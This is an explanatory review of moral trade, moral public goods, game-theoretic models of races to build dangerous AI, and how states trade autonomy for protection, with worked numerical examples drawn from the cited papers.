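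Opponents can trade as well. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Since the two gifts would roughly cancel out, they instead give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both like.

Such deals require two kinds of trust. The first, factual trust, is confidence that the other party is doing what it promised. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats. They could check on each other once a year and end the deal if either has cheated, which turns a single prisoner's dilemma into a repeated one where a cheat loses all the later gains. Or each could leave money in escrow with a third party and forfeit it for breaking the deal. If the sum is large enough, this works even when cheats are seldom caught. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, someone should break a deal that nobody could enforce and nobody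 would hear about, so a person with a strict rule against breaking promises is a safer partner.

Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would not have done the same thing without the deal. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria gained nothing from their deal. Receipts cannot show what Paul would have done otherwise, and he may not know himself. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short deals between friends, or between people of known character who can believe each other's sincere guesses about what they would have done. Governments are seldom in that position. A state that pays a rival to cancel a weapons programme has to wonder whether the rival had already decided to drop it.

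Moral trade has a mixed record. It seems to come easily to people who meet every week and can see each other vote. Legislators do it routinely, for instance when a small party supports a government's bills in return for the policy it cares about most. In the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched thousands of voters who wanted to swap votes between safe and contested states. But Repledge, a site that planned to offset Republican donations against Democratic ones in 2012 and send the money to charity, closed before arranging any trades, apparently over unresolved legal questions.

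### What many owners would fund only together

Moral trade can also start from something that everybody wants a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit themselves. Examples include poverty relief and the reduction of existential risk, although people also have selfish reasons to want existential risk reduced. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help the poor, but only if they were assured that everyone else would too.

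Imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each owner thinks a galaxy of their own copies is worth a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations. Acting alone, they all make copies. If they all switch to civilisations, each owner gets a million galaxies of something a thousandth as valuable, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

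Forethought also works through a case with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person's utility is √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*, where *x* is the number of dollars that person spends on ordinary needs, *y* is the number they spend on copies, and *g* is the number the whole world spends on the shared good. Spending on ordinary needs has diminishing returns, while spending on copies and the shared good has constant returns.

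| Who decides | Ordinary needs | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

An owner acting alone gets 0.025 units of utility from a dollar spent on copies and 0.000000000005 from a dollar spent on the shared good, so they buy copies. When all 10 billion owners contribute together, each dollar an owner gives brings 10 billion dollars to the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to that owner, twice as much as a dollar of copies. Switching benefits each owner only if more than 5 billion take part, because each values a dollar of copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good. When all 10 billion switch, each person's utility rises from 260 to 505 under the formula.

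But a person who kept their own $10,000 while everyone else paid would get about 755. Forethought finds this free-rider problem surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts. Under an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others sign. A contract that requires every signature fails if one person refuses, but if it requires only 90 per cent, each person hopes to be among the 10 per cent who don't pay. In a model with 1,000 people who value the shared good 1 per cent as much as their own, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it 0.001 per cent as much, it almost never succeeds, even though each signatory would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900. Forethought therefore prefers widely distributed power combined with a government that can tax people for shared goods they vote for.

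The result depends heavily on the assumed preferences. People today seem to give a fairly fixed share of their income to good causes, however much each dollar achieves. If that continues, they will not give more when shared goods become cheaper. Where returns to private spending diminish, many owners who fail to coordinate may fund less than a single dictator would, because the dictator runs out of private wants sooner. Participants may also prefer a good that benefits fewer people. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist who values the nation's benefit a hundred times as much as humanity's does better to pool money with 1 billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people. For existential risk, this suggests that people could spend money on national defence that might otherwise protect everyone.

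### A trade between survival and the prevention of suffering

A legislature might contain one group that mainly wants humanity to survive and another that mainly wants to prevent severe suffering. Both already have reasons to prevent catastrophic war and support careful work on AI. *Common ground for longtermists* (Baumann, 2020) also lists preventing a permanent totalitarian regime as a shared aim. Neither group can demand concessions for supporting these aims, because it would support them anyway.

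They disagree about two bills. One would build refuges for survivors of a catastrophe. The other would ban creating digital minds in large numbers, or settling other star systems, until researchers can tell whether such minds suffer. The scores below are invented.

| | Refuges | Safeguards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survival group** | +10 | −2 | +8 |
| **Suffering group** | −3 | +12 | +9 |

If each group votes on the merits and can block the other, neither bill passes and both groups get 0. If they trade votes, they get 8 and 9. In the trade, the survival group accepts a slower and more expensive expansion into space, and the suffering group accepts a better chance that humanity recovers from a catastrophe and builds the kind of future that group fears. Tomasik, whose main goal is to reduce suffering, proposes much the same exchange himself. He has serious reservations about space colonisation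 but would let others pursue it, and hopes that in return they will maintain safeguards against future suffering.

Whether the survival group should accept the deal depends on how much power the suffering group has to obstruct it. If the survival group had a 90 per cent chance of passing the refuge bill alone, its expected value without a trade would be 9, so it would turn down a deal worth 8. Below 80 per cent, it should accept. A suffering group too weak to block anything has to offer something else, such as money or staff for pandemic prevention. *Why altruists should be cooperative* (Vinding, 2020) gives small groups a further reason to be accommodating. Hostility towards other people's values invites revenge, and someone who wants to hurt altruists can harm whatever they want to protect.

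### Threats and payment for restraint

The suffering-focused group's vote against the refuge bill is honest if it would have voted that way anyway, but it is a threat if the group opposes the bill only to win concessions for stopping. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, give the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice says she will mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he agrees, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Threats are worst for people with downside-focused views, because a few that are carried out could outweigh all the gains from trade.

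Even honest offers can encourage bad behaviour. Ord points out that someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord is not very worried, because people would withdraw offers that made things worse. This is less reassuring when the danger is extinction, because a state that had paid one rival to give up a doomsday weapon could hardly refuse to pay the next.

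MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifice. Forethought doubts that all parties would accept the obvious remedy, a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

### Values that people will not sell

Some people treat a holy place, a homeland or a national right as sacred, and an offer of money for it insults them. In *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) ran experiments with Israelis and Palestinians. Violent opposition to a proposed compromise over a sacred issue increased when the proposal included material incentives, and decreased when the adversary made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

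Actors who won't trade a sacred value for money can exchange like for like instead. Tomasik concludes that bargaining with people who hold such values requires more than one currency, and Ord suggests one that buys only moral services, so that nobody has to put a cash price on a principle. Tomasik mentions Iran's nuclear programme as a modern case of a sacred value. A government that holds its sovereignty sacred might reject any payment for admitting foreign inspectors, but admit them if its rival opened its laboratories too.

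Some bargains are possible even when sacred values are at stake. For *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025), Cavatorta, Groom and Sher asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in spring 2022 to rank possible peace deals. Each deal combined eight issues, including settlements, access to holy sites and the status of Jerusalem. Of the 256 possible combinations, 55 were better on average than the status quo for both publics. A minority could still fight any concession despite these averages. The survey also predates the attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, and exposure to violence had already made Israelis less willing to compromise.

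Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, argues that people who identify completely with their group and its ideals will resist even when it could ruin them. He cites May 1940, when Britain's military prospects were bleak and its War Cabinet still decided not to negotiate with Germany under any circumstances. He admits that distrust of Hitler's promises could also explain the decision. In that case, a better offer would have failed because no one could have enforced it.

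### Overconfidence and broken promises

Compromise also fails when both sides are too confident of winning. If the ecologists and the welfarists each put their own chance of victory at 70 per cent, each demands at least 70, but on Tomasik's curve the ecologists get only 51 if the welfarists get 70. If each had estimated 60 per cent, they could still have agreed. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength, which makes agreement harder. This problem is central to the political scientist James Fearon's theory of war.

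When parties disagree about facts, they can treat each other's beliefs as evidence and revise their own. Tomasik warns that this can make a compromise less accurate if only one of them does it. Suppose Alice thinks there are about 180 countries, Bob thinks there are 210, and the right answer is 195. Averaging their views gives 195, but if Bob alone first moves to 195, the average falls to 187.5. A joint inquiry whose result binds both avoids this. Sometimes a compromise is worthwhile even if the disagreement remains. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to opposing campaigns, and each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two gifts as worth a net $500 to their own side. Sending the $2,000 to Oxfam is still better by both their lights if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own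 campaign. Ord also proposes a market in which donors set their own rate, for instance by offering to cancel each dollar they would give against 80 cents from the other side.

Lack of enforcement is the hardest of these problems when the winner gains total control. Once the ecologists have won the race, the welfarists have no way to hold them to a promise. Tomasik proposes that the factions agree on a division before anyone expands into space, and that each territory contain members of both so that they can keep each other in check locally. He also points out that a race has many intermediate steps, and that at each one a side can respond to what the other has just done. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would remove much of the need for trust, but rivals bargaining over who builds that AI can't yet use it to enforce their agreement.

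## How hostility between rivals raises the risk for both

Rivals who cannot enforce a bargain over a dangerous technology must still decide how carefully to build it. Each would prefer to be careful, but care takes time, and the other might use that time to win. How much safety they give up depends on how much each would mind losing. Researchers have modelled this problem since 2013 and still disagree about some basic points, including whether rivals are safer when they can see each other's progress.

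### A race decided by skill and risk-taking

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team doesn't care who succeeds when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

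Enmity depends partly on values, since a team that shares its rival's aims loses little if the rival succeeds. It also depends on how the winner would treat the loser. Enmity could be high between two governments with the same ideals if each expected the winner to dominate the loser, and low between two with opposite ideals if the winner would leave the loser alone.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the stronger leads by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the weaker team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it a chance of almost *s* − *Δ* of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a chance *s* of an outcome worth 1 − *e*. Overtaking is worthwhile when *s* − *Δ* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *Δ*/*e*. The leader therefore has to keep its safety down to *Δ*/*e* to stay in front. If its lead is larger than *e*, it can be completely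 safe.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6. If enmity is 0.3 or below, the weaker team would rather let the leader win than take the extra risk. When capabilities range from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster averaged over all possible leads is *e* − *e*²/3, where *e* is enmity. That is 67 per cent at an enmity of 1, 42 per cent at 0.5, and just under 10 per cent at 0.1.

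Compromise could therefore make a race safer without changing anyone's ultimate goals. A believable promise that the loser would end up nine tenths as well off as if it had won would cut enmity from 1 to 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing discoveries and merging teams. Merging also lowers the risk by reducing the number of teams. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 83 per cent for five teams and 67 per cent for two. The chance for two teams falls to 42 per cent if *μ* is 2, meaning that success depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

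### Why more information makes this race more dangerous

The model also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. For two teams, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, *μ* = 1 | Enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | Enmity 0.1, *μ* = 1 | Enmity 0.1, *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
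| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 39% | 10% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 10% | 5% |

A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every race it might be in. If it cuts safety by a small *ε*, it wins a few more races that would have been almost tied. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *se* more to it than a win by the rival. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, the cut only adds danger, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(2*e*). If both teams instead know that the race is close, each knows that a small cut will decide it, so they keep undercutting each other.

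Teams are safest throughout when they know neither their own capability nor their rival's, but knowing both can be safer than knowing only their own. At an enmity of 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough to end the competition if both teams can see it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found the same two opposing effects in a model of states with a dangerous military technology. States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory.

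Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were almost completely ignorant, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That is much less true now, so keeping everyone ignorant is no longer a realistic policy. They also warned that secrecy can prevent the trust that agreements need.

### When a pause serves each state's own interest

Governments rarely choose a safety level on a sliding scale. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give two states a simpler choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Four variables determine what each prefers:

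- The capability gap, *Δ*, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, works like enmity. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is a multiple of the value of winning safely. It can be far above 1, whereas the 2013 model never makes a disaster worse than a rival's victory at maximum enmity.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, determines how far a lead predicts who will win. When it is high, even a large lead guarantees little.

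If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a pausing state wins, there is none. Let *P* be the chance that a state's rival wins when both make the same choice, and let *B* = 0.15/*σ* represent the speed gained by racing. A state then does better to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *WP*(1 − exp(−*B*))/0.15 − 1.

It does better to pause even while its rival races if

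*C* ≥ 0.85*WP*(exp(*B*) − 1)/0.15 − 1.

Applying both conditions to the frontrunner and the laggard gives four thresholds. The table shows how high *C* must be in some sample cases.

| | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same with *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The same with *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
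| Frontrunner leading by 0.2, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard in the same race | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, the two states are equal. If both think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, they race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in the Trust world, which is an assurance game. Above 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. The fourth world, Subversion, requires a gap in capability. If the frontrunner leads by 0.2 and *C* is 3, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to take advantage of the pause.

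Between equal states, lower hostility makes a mutual pause stable at a lower *C* and reduces the cost at which each would pause alone. It also matters for laggards, since *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a laggard does not use a risky technology before catching up with the leader if the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

The optimistic results depend heavily on the 15 per cent figure for the extra risk from racing. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, but those researchers were judging advanced AI in general, not the risk added by racing. If racing gave the same speed advantage at an extra risk of only 1 per cent, equal states would need a *C* of about 38, instead of 1.6, before a mutual pause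 became stable. The model also makes a pause unusually attractive, because one of the two states still gets superintelligence, with no risk. A government that expected a pause to delay the technology for decades, or to leave some danger in place, would have less reason to accept it.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, and cite opinion polls, expert statements and the founding of government AI safety institutes. Those are signs of concern, but a government can fund an institute and still believe that losing the race would be worse.

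### Racing and pacing when rivals can respond

So far each side has chosen only once. In reality a company or state that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and the expectation of that response may be enough to restrain both. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' full speed. While the more advanced firm is above the level that safety research has reached, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. At or below that level, there is no such risk. Progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

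Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind catches up, and the leader may wait for it if the frontier is not too far above the safety level. Two firms tied at the safety level advance together at the speed of safety research.

Two cutoffs determine which strategy can last. When two tied firms slow from full speed to the speed of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the annual risk of disaster is lower than that, racing pays better than pacing even when both firms do it, and no equilibrium keeps them pacing permanently. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. If the risk is above this second cutoff, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival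 that never does. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. (If the risk grows as the firms get further ahead of safety research, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant risk.)

Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 40 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 20 per cent, while safety research moves at half that speed. The cutoffs are then 10 and 20 per cent a year. At a risk of 5 per cent a year, the firms could not be relied on to pace, even though racing for a decade would give them a 39 per cent chance of disaster. They would accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the losses to society.

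Rivalry here has a different effect from enmity in the earlier models. If the risk is constant, a larger *β* lowers the first cutoff and does not change the second. Firms that damage each other's profits gain less from racing together, so they have more to gain from slowing down together. However, these firms care about profit and have no view on who should control the future, so a firm that loses some customers is not comparable to a state that fears domination by its rival.

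Between the cutoffs, two tied firms can keep each other going slowly by threatening to race forever if the other speeds up. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. It works without a court or a treaty, but only if each firm can see what the other is doing.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

AI companies often have stronger systems internally than they have released. In an extension of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys what it has built. A firm can then race in secret for the whole delay and gain a lead that its rival can't remove by racing afterwards. In the numerical example, with future profits discounted at 25 per cent a year, firms facing a constant risk of 11 per cent can sustain pacing only if the delay is shorter than about eight months. If the risk is 15 per cent, the limit is about four years. If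 the risk is above the second cutoff, they can sustain pacing however long the delay is.

Transparency therefore helps in the 2026 model, whereas it was dangerous in the 2013 model. The two results are compatible because the models differ in what rivals learn and whether they can respond. In the 2013 model, Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single decision about safety. A team that finds itself just behind can cut corners and win, and its rivals have no chance to respond. In the 2026 model, firms learn what their rivals have been doing and can retaliate, so a firm caught cheating loses much of the benefit. For two states, this suggests that knowing the exact gap between their best systems may be dangerous just before a final, irreversible decision, while evidence that each is still holding back is useful throughout the years before it.

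Faster information can also do harm in a repeated setting. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models two firms that cannot restart once they stop, each suspecting that its rival may never stop. When news travels slowly, the firms can agree to stop on the same day. When it travels fairly fast, each would rather continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. With very fast news, a firm can safely stop first, because a rational rival will follow almost immediately. In one example, a firm believes there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If the unit of time is a year, both firms could stop together when detection takes longer than about 28 months on average, and stopping first becomes worthwhile when it takes less than about 7 months. Between those delays, every equilibrium ends in disaster.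 A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore harm rivals who barely trust each other.

People in a laboratory seem to respond to each other in roughly the way these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step. An unsafe move advanced the player by 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants took unsafe moves about as often when the maximum was 60 per cent as when it was 90. Their general appetite for risk did not predict their moves, but their rival's last move did. In an analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high after the rival had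 made one, other things equal.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was weaker and reached statistical significance only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance, and reckless players in their game risked setting back only themselves. The experiment is therefore evidence that caution and recklessness spread from one player to another, but it can't show how people behave when one player's recklessness could ruin both.

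### More rivals and disputed risks

Adding rivals usually makes a race worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry that divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if one of them succeeds. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Many firms could still, in principle, hold back. In *Racing to Ruin*, the result for two firms extends to any number if every firm sees immediately when another stops, because each stop gives the remaining firms a reason to stop too. This no longer holds if even one firm hides its work.

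The models also assume that both sides know the risk and agree about it. If they disagree, one side's low estimate can make both race, as with states A and B. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the more worried firm would slow down alone, even for a while, only if it estimated that the risk was above the second cutoff.

### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

In the models so far, rivals become more careful if the catastrophe is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails in a race that is already under way. Let *V* be the value of the technology, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each side, *I* the investment needed to deploy it and *S* the share of the benefits that goes to whoever comes second. The first to deploy expects

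(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the second expects

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe term is the same in both expressions, so its size doesn't affect which is larger. If *π* is 0.9, *I* is 1 and the second side gets nothing, it is better to be first whenever *V* is above about 1.1, however large *D* is. But deploying has a positive expected value only when *V* is above about 12 if *D* is 100, or about 112 if *D* is 1,000. Tan calls the range between 1.1 and the higher threshold the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range without making anyone more careful. In Tan's view, nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive it is to start one.

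*D* cancels out only if we assume that when one side holds back, the other will deploy immediately and with the same chance of disaster. If there is even a 1 in 20 chance that the rival will never deploy, holding back has some chance of preventing the catastrophe, and *D* matters again. With the same numbers, the value at which a state would deploy rises to about 1.7 when *D* is 100 and 6.7 when it is 1,000. Deploying at those values is still reckless, but *D* has a larger effect as the rival becomes more likely to hold back. Tan accepts that Abraham and colleagues' model, in which a large shared loss makes mutual restraint stable, may describe the period before a race begins. The main difference between the two models is therefore whether rivals can still persuade each other to stop.

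Distrust makes the problem worse. Suppose A thinks its own system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and B's has an 80 per cent chance. A then believes that deploying first would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 to A if *D* is 100. A would therefore deploy even if the technology had no other value. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. This reasoning gives the people who most fear catastrophe the strongest reason to hurry, and B may reason the same way about A.

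Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage they cause, or having the winner share the prize. Liability has a limit, since nobody could collect after an extinction. In the example with *D* at 100, the suicide region disappears if the runner-up gets about 48 per cent of the prize. It would be hard to promise such a large share credibly, but the result suggests that much of the danger in this example comes from the belief that the winner will take everything.

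### Whether winning would be decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first state to build artificial general intelligence would gain one. The most advanced AI might easily defeat a country that had only today's systems but fail to defeat a rival a few months behind. The leader would then need a wide gap, and several things could keep it narrow. Additional computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make pushing the frontier forward harder than catching up. Rivals can train their own systems on the outputs of the leader's. They may also be able to steal the model itself, since AI companies are generally thought to reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would stop the best-resourced state attackers.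 A state that was losing badly could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

The strongest reply is that AI might soon improve itself so quickly that a lead of months becomes an enormous difference in capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid development would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, and that if that happened, no state would have the advantage. This seems right, but it would not reassure a government that expected its rival to keep control. They call the evidence inconclusive and argue only that the expected prize is somewhat smaller than advocates of racing believe.

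They then adjust a standard prisoner's dilemma to reflect these arguments. In the standard version, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the added dangers of a race, and racing alone to 3 because of doubts about a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a state with these payoffs still never does worse by racing, since it gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a state's choice affects its rival's. By racing, a state convinces the other side that it has to race too, which makes the prediction of a race self-fulfilling. In 2025 they saw little sign that governments had begun to race, since states were investing relatively little in the most advanced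 systems and researchers still moved between countries.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the same two philosophers and Matthew Rendall still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They describe three dangers of a race for the United States: it might lose, it might provoke a war, or everyone might lose control of the technology. A race could provoke a war even if neither side had a decisive advantage. Some analysts worry that a superintelligent system could make a nuclear first strike possible by locating an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such systems. But governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so they may disagree widely about who is ahead. In a crisis, a state that wrongly believed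 it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might strike first.

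## When states give up autonomy for security

A state that fears a stronger rival can find a protector instead of racing to match it. For two centuries, governments have given up some of their freedom to act in exchange for protection, and a few have merged with their neighbours. This history is the best available evidence on what makes states give up autonomy, although the danger they faced usually came from an outside enemy.

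### Buying protection with influence

In 1991, the political scientist James Morrow proposed an explanation for why a strong state would defend a weak one whose army adds little, which Miyaoka sets out in *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*. The simplest theory of alliances, that states combine their armies against a common threat and separate once it is gone, doesn't explain this. Morrow defined security as a state's ability to preserve the existing arrangements it likes, and autonomy as its freedom to pursue the changes it wants. A strong state can supply security, and a weak one can offer military bases or a say over its policies in return. Morrow called an alliance asymmetric if one ally gains security and the other autonomy, and symmetric if both gain the same kind of benefit.

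Li (2018), in *Security or Autonomy?*, objects that a state may freely choose to keep things as they are. Li therefore defines autonomy more broadly, as a state's freedom to make its own foreign policy and use its own resources.

In simple form, a weak state accepts protection when

*s* × (security gained) > *a* × (autonomy lost),

where *s* and *a* are the weights it gives to each. Suppose two small states, X and Y, each have a 60 per cent chance of surviving the next decade as independent countries. A protector could raise that to 90 per cent. In return it wants a naval base and a veto over their dealings with a hostile neighbour, which both governments score as a loss of 20 points of autonomy. X gives a point of autonomy the same weight as a percentage point of security. It gains 30, loses 20 and accepts. Y gives autonomy double weight, so it gains 30, loses 40 and refuses.

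Y might still agree to a smaller concession. It would accept a base without the veto if it lost fewer than 15 points by doing so. The protector also has a minimum it will accept, because defending a client is expensive and risky. If it needs at least 12 points of influence, it can ask X for 12 to 30 points, but Y for only 12 to 15.

If the neighbour rearms and X's chance of surviving alone falls to 40 per cent, the same protection is worth 50 points, and Y will accept the original terms. But if the neighbour becomes so strong that even the protector could raise the chance only from 40 to 45 per cent, X will give up no more than 5 points and there is no deal. Johnson (2015), in *The cost of security*, found this pattern in alliance treaties, where states promised greater concessions when they were unlikely to defeat their challenger alone and when the ally greatly improved their chance of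 winning.

An ally's protection also has to be better than self-defence. If X could raise its chance of survival from 60 to 85 per cent by enlarging its army, and scored the drawbacks at 8, it would gain 17 on balance, compared with 10 from the alliance. Morrow (1993), in *Arms versus allies*, uses this choice to explain why Austria and France did not ally against Prussia in the 1860s, although both had reason to fear it. An alliance would have required each to abandon interests that conflicted with the other's, and arming separately was politically easier. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, and France lost to Prussia and its German allies in 1871.

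### Fear of the protector

A state that grants its protector a base or a veto can't foresee every way the protector will use it. Lake (1996), in *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, places security relationships on a scale from loose alliances to empires, based on who holds residual control, the right to decide whatever the parties have not settled in advance. Each state keeps that right in a loose alliance, while the dominant state holds it in an empire.

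Lake argues that states choose a point on the scale by weighing the harm from opportunism against the burden of governing the relationship. The harm from opportunism, as when a partner deserts its ally or drags it into an unwanted war, falls as the dominant state gains control. The burden of governing rises with control, and includes the limits that a dominant state has to place on its own behaviour to show that its intentions are benign. A weak state that expects exploitation will demand more of these limits, or more compensation, before it hands over authority.

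The costs below are invented.

| | Loose alliance | Joint military command | Protectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected loss from opportunism** | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cost of governing** | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| **Total** | 11 | 9 | 13 |

Here a joint command has the lowest total. If opportunism were three times as damaging, the totals would be 31, 19 and 15, and the protector would want a protectorate. With opportunism at its original level, the weak state might still suspect that the joint commander would send its troops to fight the protector's own wars. If reassuring it raised the burden of governing the joint command from 4 to 7, the loose alliance would have the lowest total.

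Lake illustrates the theory with American relations with Western Europe and Soviet relations with Eastern Europe after the Second World War. The Soviet case exposes a weakness in treating hierarchy as a bargain. Soviet troops crushed Hungary's attempt to leave the Eastern bloc in 1956, so its continued membership is little evidence that Hungarians thought protection was worth losing autonomy. Wig (2011), in *The Correlates of Subordination*, notes that the bargain requires only that the subordinate country's elites consent, in the sense that they don't resist much.

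Where a client can refuse, its decision depends partly on whether it believes the protector's account of the threat. In Li's game-theoretic model, the protector may be an expansionist that values control over its client for its own sake, and the client can't be sure. Suppose the client has been asked for more authority and thinks only an expansionist would have asked. Let *t* be its estimate of the chance that the outside threat is high. Closer cooperation is worth *H* to it if the threat is high and *L* if it is low. Agreement would cost it autonomy worth *K*, but if it refuses, the protector will punish it and take a fraction *d* of that autonomy anyway. It agrees if

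*tH* + (1 − *t*)*L* > (1 − *d*)*K*.

With *H* = 10, *L* = 2, *K* = 12 and *d* = ½, the client agrees only if it thinks a high threat is more likely than not. If *K* is 16, the client has to be more than 75 per cent sure of a high threat.

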